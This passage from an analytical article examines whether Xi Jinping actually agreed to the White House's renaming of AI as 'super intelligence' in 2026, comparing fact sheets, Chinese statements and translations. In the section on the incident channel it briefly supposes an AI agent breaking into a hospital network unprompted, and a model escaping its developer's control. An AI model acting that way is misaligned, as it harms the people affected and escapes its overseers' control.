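# The White House statement that Xi Jinping agreed to call AI "super intelligence"

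## The state visit and the two meanings of "super intelligence"

Xi Jinping, the president of China, made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. Late on the last evening, the White House said in a fact sheet listing the visit's results that Xi and President Donald Trump had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI) rather than "artificial intelligence" (AI). Asked about this the next day, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry said that China respected the American choice of term, but did not say that China would use it. China's own list of the results uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI". Whether Xi agreed to the new term is therefore open to dispute. So is the term's meaning, because AI researchers had for decades used almost the same word for something much narrower.

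### The order of events

The visit was Trump and Xi's third meeting since Trump's return to office, after Busan in October 2025 and Beijing in May 2026. Three days after the new name appeared in a speech, the White House said Xi had agreed to it, and an American order followed four days later.

- 22 September: Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in New York that American documents would from then on call AI "super intelligence".
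- 24 September: Trump and Xi held their formal talks at the White House, and a state dinner followed. Before the talks Trump had posted that "Super Intelligence (SI)" would be a big topic, according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a 'big topic' with Xi* (2026).
- 25 September: The two presidents and their wives had tea at the White House and went on to the National Archives, as described in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026), and the visit ended. Trump posted that Xi "seemed to like" the name, a remark quoted in Al Jazeera's *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit went online at 11:29 that night, Washington time.
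- 26 September: China's Foreign Ministry gave its answer, which appeared in Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, also published China's list of results that day.
- 29 September: Trump signed an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies, to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order has the title "President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence".

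The order came after the White House announced that Xi had agreed to the name. At the time of the announcement, the only basis for the name was one speech and some posts on Truth Social, Trump's social network.

### The speech and Trump's reasons

Trump spoke at the United Nations on 22 September, according to the transcript and the news reports of the day, though WIRED magazine later dated the speech to the 23rd. He spoke for about 38 minutes, by the timings in Roll Call's *Factbase Transcripts*. Half an hour in, he turned from immigration to AI, said that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it, and renamed it "super intelligence". *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) quotes him as saying that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake, and it is not fake". *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*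 (Walker, 2026) quotes him as saying that all American documents "and hopefully the world's" would use "the much more accurate term" from then on.

A president can give instructions about the wording of American documents but can only hope that others will follow, and Trump seemed aware of this. "Let's see if I have any power," he went on, in the longer passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), and he added that he would find out pretty soon. The leaders who spoke after him kept saying "artificial intelligence", as Borenstein (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*. One of them, President Alexander Stubb of Finland, called artificial intelligence the most consequential technology in human history, so it is very unlikely that he kept the old name out of a low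 opinion of the technology.

Trump introduced the name "super intelligence" (SI) while arguing against international control of AI. Less than an hour before he spoke, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked for more oversight of AI and for "responsible pacing" of its development. Trump answered that people who warned of disaster from AI were the same people who had warned of disaster from climate change, and that his government would encourage super intelligence rather than restrict it. He also said that whoever wins SI wins, and that the United States was leading China "by a lot". Two days later he discussed the subject with China's president, using the new name.

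Trump had disliked the old name for at least a year by then. In July 2025, he told a meeting of technology leaders and investors that he did not like anything artificial and that AI was "genius, pure genius", according to Firstpost's *'It's pure genius': Trump wants to rename 'artificial intelligence' because* (2025). A few days before the UN speech, he asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "superior", "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence. Kovac reported the options, and Walker reported that "superior intelligence" won at least one poll. Trump then chose "super", which was not among the options. In a post of 28 November, two months after the speech, Trump (2026) repeated his objection. He complained that Fox News and The Wall Street Journal never used the new name and wrote, "It's SUPER, not Artificial!"

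Walker suggests a political motive as well. Trump pushed for the new name during protests over data centers and worry about lost jobs, soon after researchers at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI had warned that they did not fully understand what they were building. A more flattering name might help with a distrustful public. That is an inference from the timing, but Trump's own stated reason was the sound of the word "artificial". The executive order, as quoted in *'Artificial' or 'super'?* (Schwartz, 2026), gives another reason, which is that AI's current capabilities go far beyond "what was envisioned" when the old term came into use.

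### Where "artificial intelligence" comes from

The term "artificial intelligence" is about seventy years old. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), WIRED traced it to a 1950s meeting of scientists at Dartmouth College, in New Hampshire, where John McCarthy proposed it as the name of the new field. McCarthy, a mathematician in his twenties, had already used the term in the title of a 1955 funding proposal for the meeting, which he wrote with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. The four men started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group might make a significant advance on one or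 more of these problems in one summer.

That timetable was hopeless, but the aims were ambitious, which fits poorly with the reason given in the executive order. Today's systems far exceed anything a computer of 1955 could do. It is much less clear that they exceed what McCarthy and his colleagues envisioned, which was a machine that simulates every feature of intelligence and improves itself.

Trump's complaint has some basis. "Artificial" in McCarthy's phrase means made by people, as in an artificial lake, which is a real lake. But the word can also mean imitation, as in artificial flowers, and Trump took it that way. The American philosopher John Haugeland had a similar worry in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985) and suggested "synthetic intelligence" instead, because a synthetic diamond is a real diamond, unlike an imitation one. "Synthetic" avoids the suggestion of fakery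 without implying anything about how clever the machine is, whereas "super" implies, or at least seems to imply, that it is very clever.

The complaint is also specific to English. The Chinese term for AI is 人工智能 (*rengong zhineng*), and *rengong* means human work or workmanship, which does not suggest "fake" to a Chinese reader. Xi might have had other reasons for liking the new name, but this one would have meant little in his own language.

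### What "superintelligence" already meant

"Superintelligence", written as one word, has a separate history. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the idea in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human ability far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the later concern about losing control of AI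 goes back to that condition.

Most writers now use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition. His book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom gives a chess program as an example of a system that doesn't qualify, because it may beat every human player but is good only at chess.

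A spam filter is super intelligence in the administration's usage but not by Bostrom's definition. A common type uses many thousands of emails that people have marked as junk or wanted to learn which words and senders appear more often in junk. It then scores each new message and moves those with high scores to another folder. The filter meets neither part of Bostrom's definition because it does only one thing, and a patient person could do it about as well, though more slowly. The administration uses "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence" as the name of the whole field. Engineers have long considered spam filters an ordinary use of AI, so the new name includes them, along with the chess program and the software that suggests the next word on a phone. It would also include a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, but would not distinguish it from a spam filter.

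The day after the UN speech, Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) pointed out that the term already described hypothetical machines that surpass humans across a broad range of tasks. Walker wrote that it was unclear whether Trump meant to invoke the existing concept, and the White House did not immediately answer her question about it. The evidence is fairly strong that he did not. The other names he tried out were "superior", "extreme", "supreme" and "genius", all terms of praise, and he applied "super intelligence" to AI as it stood, without suggesting that it had just passed some threshold. He also slipped back into saying "AI" midway through the same speech, corrected himself, and plainly took the two names to mean the same thing.

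So if Xi did agree to the name, he agreed only to a label, without conceding that machines already outdo people in nearly every field or soon will. The two meanings are hard to keep apart in the reporting, because the terms sound the same and differ in print only by a space. The Associated Press printed Trump's words at the UN as "superintelligence is no exception", while Slashdot has "super intelligence" in the same sentence. The headline in The News International uses one word, and the post it quotes uses two. A reader who knows Bostrom's definition could easily think that a channel between Washington and Beijing for "SI incidents" is meant for a machine that has escaped human control, but the White House uses the phrase for any serious incident involving AI.

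### Fact sheets, readouts and joint statements

How much weight the word "agreed" carries depends on the kind of document it appears in. A fact sheet lists what one government says a meeting or an order achieved, and that government chooses the items and the wording. A readout is one government's account of a conversation between leaders, usually a few paragraphs on the subjects they discussed and the points it wants on record. Neither document needs the other government's consent. Officials of both governments negotiate a joint statement, often word by word and in both languages, before the two governments issue it together. A joint statement is usually a political commitment rather than a treaty, but neither side can easily claim afterwards that the wording was the other's.

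The claim about the name comes from a White House fact sheet. In its report of the Foreign Ministry's answer, Xinhua loosely called the document a "U.S. readout", which also attributes the wording to the U.S. side. China published its own results in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

Each list reflects the interests of the government that wrote it. The White House list included Chinese plans to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, according to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list omits coal but includes a reminder that the two countries were allies in the Second World War. Elsewhere the wording is nearly identical. Both texts describe a "constructive" relationship "of strategic stability on the basis of respect, fairness, and reciprocity", a phrase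 long enough that officials almost certainly agreed on it beforehand.

Matching language like this is the best sign of real agreement that two separate lists can give. An item that only one government reports is harder to judge. Xi may have made a formal commitment, made a friendly remark over dinner, or merely not objected while his host talked, and an American official writing up the visit that night could have recorded any of these as "agreed".

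## What Trump and the White House said Xi agreed to

On the morning of Friday 25 September, Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. About thirteen hours later, the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use it. The second claim is much stronger, and the administration does not appear to have publicly explained the change.

### The Truth Social post

Trump posted on Truth Social the morning after the state dinner. webindia123's *Trump says Xi agreed to his "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency ANI, is time-stamped 10:30 am Washington time, so he must have posted before then. He called the meeting very productive for both countries. He wrote that Xi, "like almost everyone else", had "seemed to like" replacing the "poorly and inaccurately named" term AI with "Super Intelligence", which he called far more accurate. He added,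 "Everyone last night agreed, also."

The word "seemed" makes this a report of an impression. Xi spoke through an interpreter at the White House, so Trump probably formed the impression from the interpreter's English and Xi's manner. Xi was also very complimentary during the visit. According to ABC News' *Trump-Xi takeaways* (2026), he told the Trumps on Friday that everything about it was of "the highest order of perfection". He could easily have praised the term "super intelligence" out of politeness without agreeing to adopt it himself.

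The remark about "everyone" is harder to interpret. "Last night" refers to the state dinner. Al Jazeera's *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* reports that the guests included Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Elon Musk, who sat at the main table with the two presidents. "Also" may imply that Xi had agreed too, or Trump may just have been listing more people who liked the name. Either way, many of the guests were American business leaders, who couldn't agree to anything on behalf of a government, so "agreed" in the post probably means something like "shared my opinion". If the officials who wrote the fact sheet that night took the word from Trump in that sense, they were claiming less than most readers have supposed.

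The claim that Xi agreed appeared in the press before the White House made it. ANI reported that Trump said Xi "seemed to agree", which is stronger than "seemed to like", and the headline on webindia123 also leaves out "seemed".

### Friday's briefing

*Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), a short article by the staff of the trade site ChinaTechNews, reports that American officials also briefed reporters on the results of the summit that Friday and consistently said "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The article doesn't name the officials or give the time of the briefing, but its account is easy to believe, since Trump had told the United Nations three days earlier that American documents would use the name. The briefing is evidence that the administration had begun to follow Trump's wishes before he signed an order, but it has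 almost no bearing on what Xi agreed to, because officials working for Trump would have used his term whatever Xi had said about it.

Reporters do not seem to have learned much about the results from the briefing. At 7:43 that evening, ABC News still described any concrete American gains as "shrouded in mystery". Trump had talked of "tremendous strides" without specifying them, and had added on Truth Social only that he and Xi planned to meet twice more before the end of the year. The briefing may have come later in the evening, or the officials may have kept the details for the fact sheet.

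ABC News also judged that Trump had been less interested in reassuring people about the dangers of AI than in getting Xi to accept the new name. If so, Trump very likely raised the name with Xi himself, and Xi must have responded somehow. White House staff are therefore unlikely to have made up the whole exchange, but they may have overstated how far Xi agreed.

### The sentence on the name

That night's fact sheet presented Trump's impression as an agreement. The fullest version of its sentence about the name is a Chinese translation published by Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, in *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026). Translated back into English, it says the leaders of the two countries agreed to use the term "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence" for the emerging technology in question. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)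 gives almost the same account, reporting that the two leaders "agreed on using the term".

The White House's verb "use" most naturally means that Xi agreed to say "super intelligence" himself, not just that he welcomed the name or didn't object to American officials using it. It is less clear whether he agreed to this on anyone else's behalf. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that "the two sides" agreed to refer to AI by the new name or its abbreviation. An agreement between two sides would presumably extend to ministries and official documents, whereas an agreement between two leaders might cover only what they say to each other. CBS News and Sputnik both have "leaders", so the narrower wording is more likely to be the original.

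News outlets repeated the sentence widely over the following days, some with "the White House said" attached and some without. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) at one point states flatly that both leaders agreed to the name. These reports add no evidence, because they all go back to the same fact sheet.

In Sputnik's summary, the sentence on the name comes before the items on the SI Dialogue and the incident channel, which makes sense because both items use the new name. The document's title is about Trump advancing "a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China" while hosting a historic visit, so the name was not its main subject.

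Below the title, the text opens with the label "DELIVERING FOR AMERICANS". The label is attached to the opening sentence, which describes how Trump and his wife received Xi and Peng Liyuan that week. The White House fact sheet on Trump's trip to Beijing in May has "CONTRIBUTING TO PEACE AND PROSPERITY" in the same position. Such labels are house style and are weak evidence about any single item below them, including whether the White House counted the new name among the things Trump had delivered.

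### The other items, and the word "agreed"

Most of the fact sheet is about trade and security. The South Korean news agency Yonhap gives the fullest account of it in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls on int'l waterways* (2026). The fact sheet's wording suggests that its writers distinguished between several degrees of success.

| Subject | What happened, according to the fact sheet |
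|---|---|
| North Korea and Russia | The leaders discussed them |
| Refined petroleum | Trump urged Xi to increase production |
| Rare earths and other critical minerals | The two countries continue to work on American concerns about shortages |
| Coal | China plans to import at least 10 million tonnes in both 2027 and 2028 |
| Tariffs | The two countries reached consensus on recommendations for better treatment of $30 billion of goods each way |
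| Iran | The leaders agreed that it can never have a nuclear weapon |
| International waterways | The leaders agreed that no country or institution can be allowed to charge tolls |
| The name of AI | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" |
| SI Dialogue | The two countries established it |
| Incident channel | The two countries agreed to establish it |

The tariff item came from the Board of Trade, which the two governments use to manage trade in goods that neither considers sensitive. The leaders chartered it in Beijing in May, along with a Board of Investment to discuss investment, and put both into operation at the September summit. The Board of Trade also started a working group on barriers to farm exports. According to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026), the United States also asked China to restrict the chemicals used to make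 fentanyl.

The White House's range of verbs counts in its favor. It wrote that Trump had urged some things and that the leaders had discussed others, and didn't use "agreed" for every item. It also didn't always make the results sound as large as possible. On tariffs it reported recommendations, whereas the Chinese list published by Xinhua includes "an arrangement for a 30-billion-U.S.-dollar reciprocal tariff reduction", which sounds more final.

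On the other hand, of the items in the table that the fact sheet says the leaders "agreed" on, only the name for AI has no counterpart in China's list. In that list, the two heads of state agree that Iran should honor its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons and that nobody may impose tolls on international waterways, and the two countries agree to the incident channel. Leaving the name out doesn't amount to denying that Xi agreed to it. A government may well consider a name too trivial to include, although this list does include two giant pandas going to Atlanta.

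### The SI Dialogue and the incident channel

According to the fact sheet, the two countries are establishing the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and ...", and the "next exchange" will occur by November 2026. They also agree to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

The White House described the SI Dialogue as already existing when the visit ended, and the channel as still only a plan. The word "next" implies that at least one exchange had taken place, presumably at the summit or in the talks that prepared it. The White House's date was a deadline that officials could have met by talking in October, whereas Xinhua's version has "in November". Yonhap took the White House's date to refer to the meeting that Trump and Xi were expected to have that month in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies.

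If Yonhap was right, the next exchange might be a conversation between two presidents, with AI as one subject among many. If not, it might be a day-long meeting of specialists to compare, say, how each country tests new models for dangerous abilities. The three sentences do not specify who takes part, and they do not commit either government to reach a decision or publish anything. A delegation could satisfy the requirement to "exchange views" by listening and reading out a statement.

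The American side seems to have wanted it that way. As the SI Dialogue began, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the United States was committed to dialogue on super intelligence but that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan, who quotes the post, adds that Kratsios rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for the technology, a phrase that echoes Trump's UN speech.

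"Incidents" is the vaguest word in the three sentences. Stan notes that the White House did not define it, and Berkowitz points out that it is unclear what kinds of notification each government would give the other. For example, an AI agent belonging to a company in Shenzhen could break into an American hospital's network. If the company told it to, this is an ordinary cyberattack with a new tool, and the two governments already have ways to complain about those. If nobody told it to, it may be the kind of event the channel is for. But the governments might not know which it was for several days, when the channel would be most useful. It is also unclear what would happen if an American company lost control of a model inside its own data center and regained it an hour later. The announcement does not indicate whether Washington would have to tell Beijing, or whether the company would have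 to tell Washington first.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on the channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, according to Berkowitz. Stan writes that the United States proposed an alert system at those talks for AI incidents that count as national security threats. The sentence on the channel does not limit it to such threats. The negotiators may have dropped that limit or left the details for later.

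Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The real hotline was a pair of teleprinter links, which Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis under a memorandum that both governments signed in June 1963. The memorandum did not define an emergency, just as the fact sheet does not define an incident, but it specified the equipment at each end and the route of the main cable, through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. The published terms of the incident channel include no such details. There is still better evidence for the channel than for the name, because both governments announced the channel, according to CBS News.

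### What Xi said

The American statements are very good evidence of what the US government claims but much weaker evidence of what Xi said, because none of them quotes him about the name.

Xi's public remarks do not show how he answered the proposal, which Trump made during the formal talks or over dinner. Xi gave his speech at the arrival ceremony on 24 September, before the talks. In the English text, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), he called both countries "leading nations in artificial intelligence" and said that the development of AI must always remain under human control.

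Chinese accounts of the talks don't show whether Xi adopted Trump's new name for AI either. In the account that Sputnik summarizes, both men use the ordinary Chinese term, 人工智能, and Trump tells Xi that AI concerns the future of humanity. Trump was already promoting the new name by then, but he may have slipped back into the old one, as he did at the United Nations. It is at least as likely that whoever wrote the summary replaced his new term with the standard Chinese one. Because the summary may have changed Trump's words, it is weak evidence of whether Xi ever repeated them.

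What Xi thought he was agreeing to may also depend on how the interpreter handled "super intelligence". The obvious Chinese translation is 超级智能 (*chaoji zhineng*), which Sputnik used. But 超级智能 is also the main title of the Chinese edition of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Written Chinese does not put spaces between words, so it loses the space that separates Trump's name for AI from the technical term in English. If the interpreter used this translation, Xi may have thought that Trump was talking about machines far more capable than people, and a polite reply to that would not have been about renaming the field. If the interpreter left the name in English, Xi may have taken it as a question about American usage only.

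Xi's commitment would have been larger or smaller depending on which of these he agreed to. Tolerating the name in American documents would have required nothing of him. Using it in English texts about the SI Dialogue would have been a small courtesy. Adopting 超级智能 as the general Chinese word for AI would have meant changing the vocabulary of a very large number of laws, plans and ministries. It would also have meant applying the term to ordinary software such as spam filters, when Chinese readers of Bostrom know it as the name for machines that surpass humanity. The sentence in the fact sheet is compatible with the second and third of these, and it specifies neither a language nor a kind of document, but it is very hard to believe that Xi agreed to the third over dinner.

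A transcript or the interpreters' notes might resolve this, but neither government appears to have released any. Another participant's account would also help, but so far only Trump seems to have publicly described Xi's reaction, and he used the word "seemed". Other American officials spoke about the summit that Friday. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, talked to Al Jazeera about the need for communication channels on AI. David Perdue, the US ambassador to China, told Fox News that Trump had challenged Xi over Chinese support for Iran, and insisted that China had made a "commitment not to engage in assistance". Neither man mentions a commitment about the name in the published reports of these interviews.

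## What the Chinese government said

Within two days of the talks at the White House, the Chinese government published an account of them, a list of the visit's results and a written answer to a question about the name "super intelligence". All three call the technology 人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AI, and none mentions the White House's claim that Xi agreed to the new name.

### Xi's remarks in the talks

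Xinhua published its Chinese account of the talks online at 4:11 pm Washington time on 24 September, after the presidents' morning meeting but before the state dinner. The account is therefore evidence only about the formal talks, and could not have included any praise Xi may have given the name over dinner.

Xi's remarks on AI take up one paragraph. He described China and the United States as major AI powers that compete but can also cooperate, and said each should develop its own strengths instead of guarding against the other. He proposed that they continue their dialogue on AI, exchange views on its risks and benefits, and work together to stop people from misusing it or using it for harm. He also wanted humans to keep control of AI. The ministry's English version, which webindia123 quotes, is slightly warmer than the Chinese. It uses the phrase "draw on each other's strengths", whereas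 各展所长 (*ge zhan suo chang*) means only that each side does what it is good at.

The term 人工智能 appears six times in the account, five times in Xi's remarks and once in Trump's. If officials standardized Trump's wording, they could have done the same to Xi's. They also had a reason to avoid 超级智能 ("super intelligence") where Xi insisted on human control, because readers who knew the term's older meaning would have thought he was warning about superintelligence rather than talking about AI in general.

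Xi's word "continue" (继续) helps explain the "next exchange" in the American fact sheet. China Media Group's state radio feature *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵* (2026) reports that the two governments held their first dialogue on AI just before the visit, as part of their trade consultations. In May they had agreed to hold such talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). So the White House gave a new name to something China had already named.

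### China's list of results

Xinhua published the list in Chinese at 3:53 pm Beijing time on 26 September, almost four and a half hours after the White House posted its fact sheet. The seventh of the eight items covers AI. It calls the talks 中美人工智能对话, the "China-US AI Dialogue", and the incident channel 人工智能事件的沟通渠道, a "communication channel for AI incidents".

The Foreign Ministry's English version of this item is very close to the White House's text. The dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", and the two countries will set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House used the same phrases, with "SI" in place of "AI". Officials must have worked from a shared English draft, or at least from notes that both sides had seen.

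Nobody has published that draft, so it is unclear which term it contained. The officials may have decided that each government would use its own term. They did something similar with the countries' names, which appear as "China-U.S." in Beijing's text and "U.S.-China" in Washington's. Governments routinely put their own country first in their copy of a shared text, and nobody treats this as a disagreement. Alternatively, the draft may have used "AI" throughout, and White House staff may have replaced it on Friday night.

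The officials who wrote the list used 同意 (*tongyi*, "agree") six times, including for the AI dialogue, the incident channel and a planned military memorandum on crisis communication. For the work of the trade negotiators they used 认可 (*renke*, "accept" or "approve"). The Foreign Ministry used neither verb when it described China's attitude to the new name a few hours later.

### The written answer of 26 September

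The ministry published its answer about two and a half hours after the list. The state broadcaster CCTV carried it at 6:20 pm, and the ministry's Spokesperson's Office also posted it, as *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* ("Foreign Ministry spokesperson answers a reporter's question on the AI issue", 2026). That day was a Saturday, and the ministry usually briefs the press on weekdays. The text contains one question and one answer, and doesn't identify the reporter or the spokesperson.

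The reporter noted that the American side had used 超级智能 ("super intelligence") instead of 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") when presenting the results of the visit, and asked for China's comment. The reporter did not ask whether Xi had agreed to the name, so the spokesperson could answer fully without confirming or denying that he had. If the ministry arranged the question in advance, as foreign ministries sometimes do, it avoided the hardest part of the subject.

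The spokesperson begins by saying that the two heads of state discussed AI in depth when they met, but does not say whether the name "super intelligence" came up. The rest of the answer appears below, phrase by phrase, next to the English that Xinhua published that night.

| Chinese | Literal translation | Xinhua's English |
|---|---|---|
| 关于人工智能表述问题 | On the question of the wording for AI | "On what term to use for artificial intelligence" |
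| 中方重视美方的立场 | the Chinese side attaches importance to the American side's position | "China attaches importance to the position of the U.S. side" |
| 也尊重美方的提法 | and also respects the American side's formulation | "and respects their choice of the term" |
| 人工智能技术正在持续发展 | AI technology is continuing to develop | "the advancement of AI is an ongoing process" |
| 各方可以结合最新形势 | all parties can, in light of the latest situation, | "in light of how the process may evolve" |
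| 加强交流、深入探讨、寻求共识 | increase exchanges, hold in-depth discussions and seek consensus | "more communication and in-depth exchange of views to seek consensus" |

重视 (*zhongshi*, "attaches importance to") is a stock courtesy. It shows that China knows the Americans care about the matter but commits China to very little, since a ministry can attach importance to a complaint and then reject it.

A 提法 (*tifa*, "formulation") is a set way of putting something. In *Doing Things with Words in Chinese Politics* (1992), the historian Michael Schoenhals describes how the Communist Party tells officials and editors which formulations to use and which to avoid. He treats control over formulations as a form of power. A Chinese official would not casually adopt another government's formulation, but the word *tifa* itself implies neither approval nor disapproval.

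The spokesperson also uses 美方的 ("the American side's") twice, once for the position and once for the formulation. This would be an odd way to describe something both presidents had adopted. When the two leaders have agreed on something, Chinese officials normally credit Xi as well, as in the list.

The last sentence uses the word consensus (共识, *gongshi*), which also appears in the Chinese title of the list, 中美达成八点成果共识. Chinese officials had listed the visit's points of consensus that same afternoon, and the name was not among them. The spokesperson then described consensus as something still to be sought. This is fairly good evidence that the ministry did not consider the name settled, but the spokesperson didn't specify what the consensus would be about and may have meant AI policy in general.

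This consensus would be among 各方, "all parties", not 双方, "both sides", the usual expression for China and the United States. If the name needs the consent of all parties, Trump and Xi could not have settled it between themselves. Two days after that statement, another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that China valued the central role of the United Nations in governing AI, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. He also offered to keep talking to Washington through the "intergovernmental dialogue on AI", using the old name.

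### How the answer changed in translation

Xinhua's English version is mostly accurate but makes the answer sound a little more distant. It uses the word "choice", which has no equivalent in the Chinese text, in both the headline and the body, emphasizing that the decision was America's. It renders "the latest situation" as "how the process may evolve", which shifts the reference from the present to the future and makes any consensus seem further away. It also opens with China's respect for the American term, while the spokesperson opened with the leaders' discussion.

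Other translators also had trouble with 提法. *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* uses the more literal "U.S. formulation". The Japanese edition of the *People's Daily* website uses 呼称, a name or designation, in *AIの呼称について外交部報道官が記者の質問に回答* (人民網日本語版, 2026). China Radio International's Korean service chose 표현, "expression", and wrote in its headline that China would seek consensus, though the spokesperson had said only that all parties could. All of them kept "respects" rather than using "accepts" or "agrees with", as did the Singaporean broadcaster CNA in its headline, *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

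### What "respects" commits China to

The two governments had just added 尊重 (*zunzhong*, "respects") to their description of the relationship. According to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters at the end of the visit that the word in that description meant respecting each other's sovereignty and territorial integrity, choice of social system and development path, and core interests and major concerns.

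In Wang's definition, respecting something does not mean copying it. China respects America's choice of social system, for example, but does not intend to hold contested presidential elections. Two Chinese scholars explained the word in much the same way in the China Media Group feature. Diao Daming, of Renmin University, said that the two countries should manage their differences on the basis of respect, which assumes that the differences will continue. Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan University, called respect an attitude and reciprocity a result. All three were discussing the whole relationship, not the name for AI, but the ministry used the same word in the same week and had good reason to use it consistently.

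The ministry had used the verb this way before. After Trump won the November 2024 presidential election, it said that China respected the choice of the American people and congratulated him. That statement recognized who would govern the United States and did not oblige China to do anything beyond dealing with him.

"Respects" leaves the Americans free to say "super intelligence" without committing China to the term. "Agrees" would have made the name a shared decision, and "supports" (支持, *zhichi*) would have meant that China wanted it to succeed. "Respects" is still friendlier than "noted", which the spokesperson could have used instead. The spokesperson could also have pointed out that "artificial intelligence" is the established term around the world, but that would have contradicted Trump in public.

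China also achieved a diplomatic goal at the summit when "respect" was added to the two countries' description of their relationship, the subject of Yew's (2026) commentary for The Straits Times, *In Washington, Xi got the word he wanted*. Both governments' lists include that word, but only the American list includes Trump's "super intelligence", and the ministry had little to lose by being gracious about his term.

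### How Chinese media and commentators received the name

The Chinese translation of "super intelligence", 超级智能, was already in use before Xi reached Washington. On 23 September the Shanghai news site Guancha, drawing on a report from the French agency AFP, published *特朗普：“人工智能”一词低估了这项技术，美国将改称“超级智能”* (2026). The headline means that Trump thinks the term "artificial intelligence" underestimates the technology and that the United States will call it 超级智能 instead. The article leaves out Trump's remark that "artificial" sounds fake, a remark that makes little sense in Chinese.

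Chinese outlets used 超级智能 ("super intelligence") only when quoting the Americans, and used 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") in their own reporting. Thirteen minutes after Xinhua published the list, the business outlet Caixin ran *中美达成八点成果共识 同意建立人工智能事件的沟通渠道* (2026), whose headline describes the incident channel as one for 人工智能 incidents. Xinhua's English-language flash, *Urgent* (2026), refers to a "dialogue on artificial intelligence". The state radio feature discusses the results, including pandas, with three scholars and does not mention the new name.

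Commentators who did discuss it were mostly scornful. On 2 October *China Youth Daily*, the newspaper of the Communist Youth League, ran a column by Guan Jianbin (关健斌), *观察｜从特朗普给AI改名说起* (2026). Guan heads an institute at the Development Research Center of the State Council, the Chinese cabinet's think tank. He groups the name with the "Gulf of America" and Trump's August 2026 order to rename Lake Ontario, and calls them all "symbolic politics", an easy way to look strong when real reforms are difficult.

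Guan sees three motives behind Trump's renaming of AI: to draw attention away from its risks and so spare American companies from regulation, to take control of how the world defines the technology by overturning a term that scholars everywhere have used for decades, and to publicize the idea that America leads an "intelligence revolution". Guan also objects that 超级智能 already has an older, narrower meaning among scholars, and that applying it to today's systems inflates expectations.

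Two days later, the magazine *South Wind Window* (南风窗) made a similar complaint in *改名大师特朗普，对AI动手了* (2026), whose title calls Trump a "master of renaming". It reported that people in the computer industry would not accept (认可) his formulation (提法). It argued that the name exaggerates what AI can do and won't change what the rest of the world calls it. It also asked what those in power want to hide by renaming the technology, noting that even the head of Anthropic had called for AI development to slow down that month. The magazine wrongly credited Bostrom with inventing the term "superintelligence" in 2014, though he and others had used it well before then.

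Guan's column is the better evidence about Xi. It does not mention Xi agreeing to the name, and it treats the name as a foreign government's attempt to seize the power of definition. An editor at an official newspaper is unlikely to have printed this a week after the summit if they thought Xi had adopted the term. The editor may not have known of the White House's claim, which Xinhua left out of its reports on the list and the answer. But if Xi had decided to change the official Chinese word for AI, the cabinet's think tank would presumably have known.

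### Three explanations and how to test them

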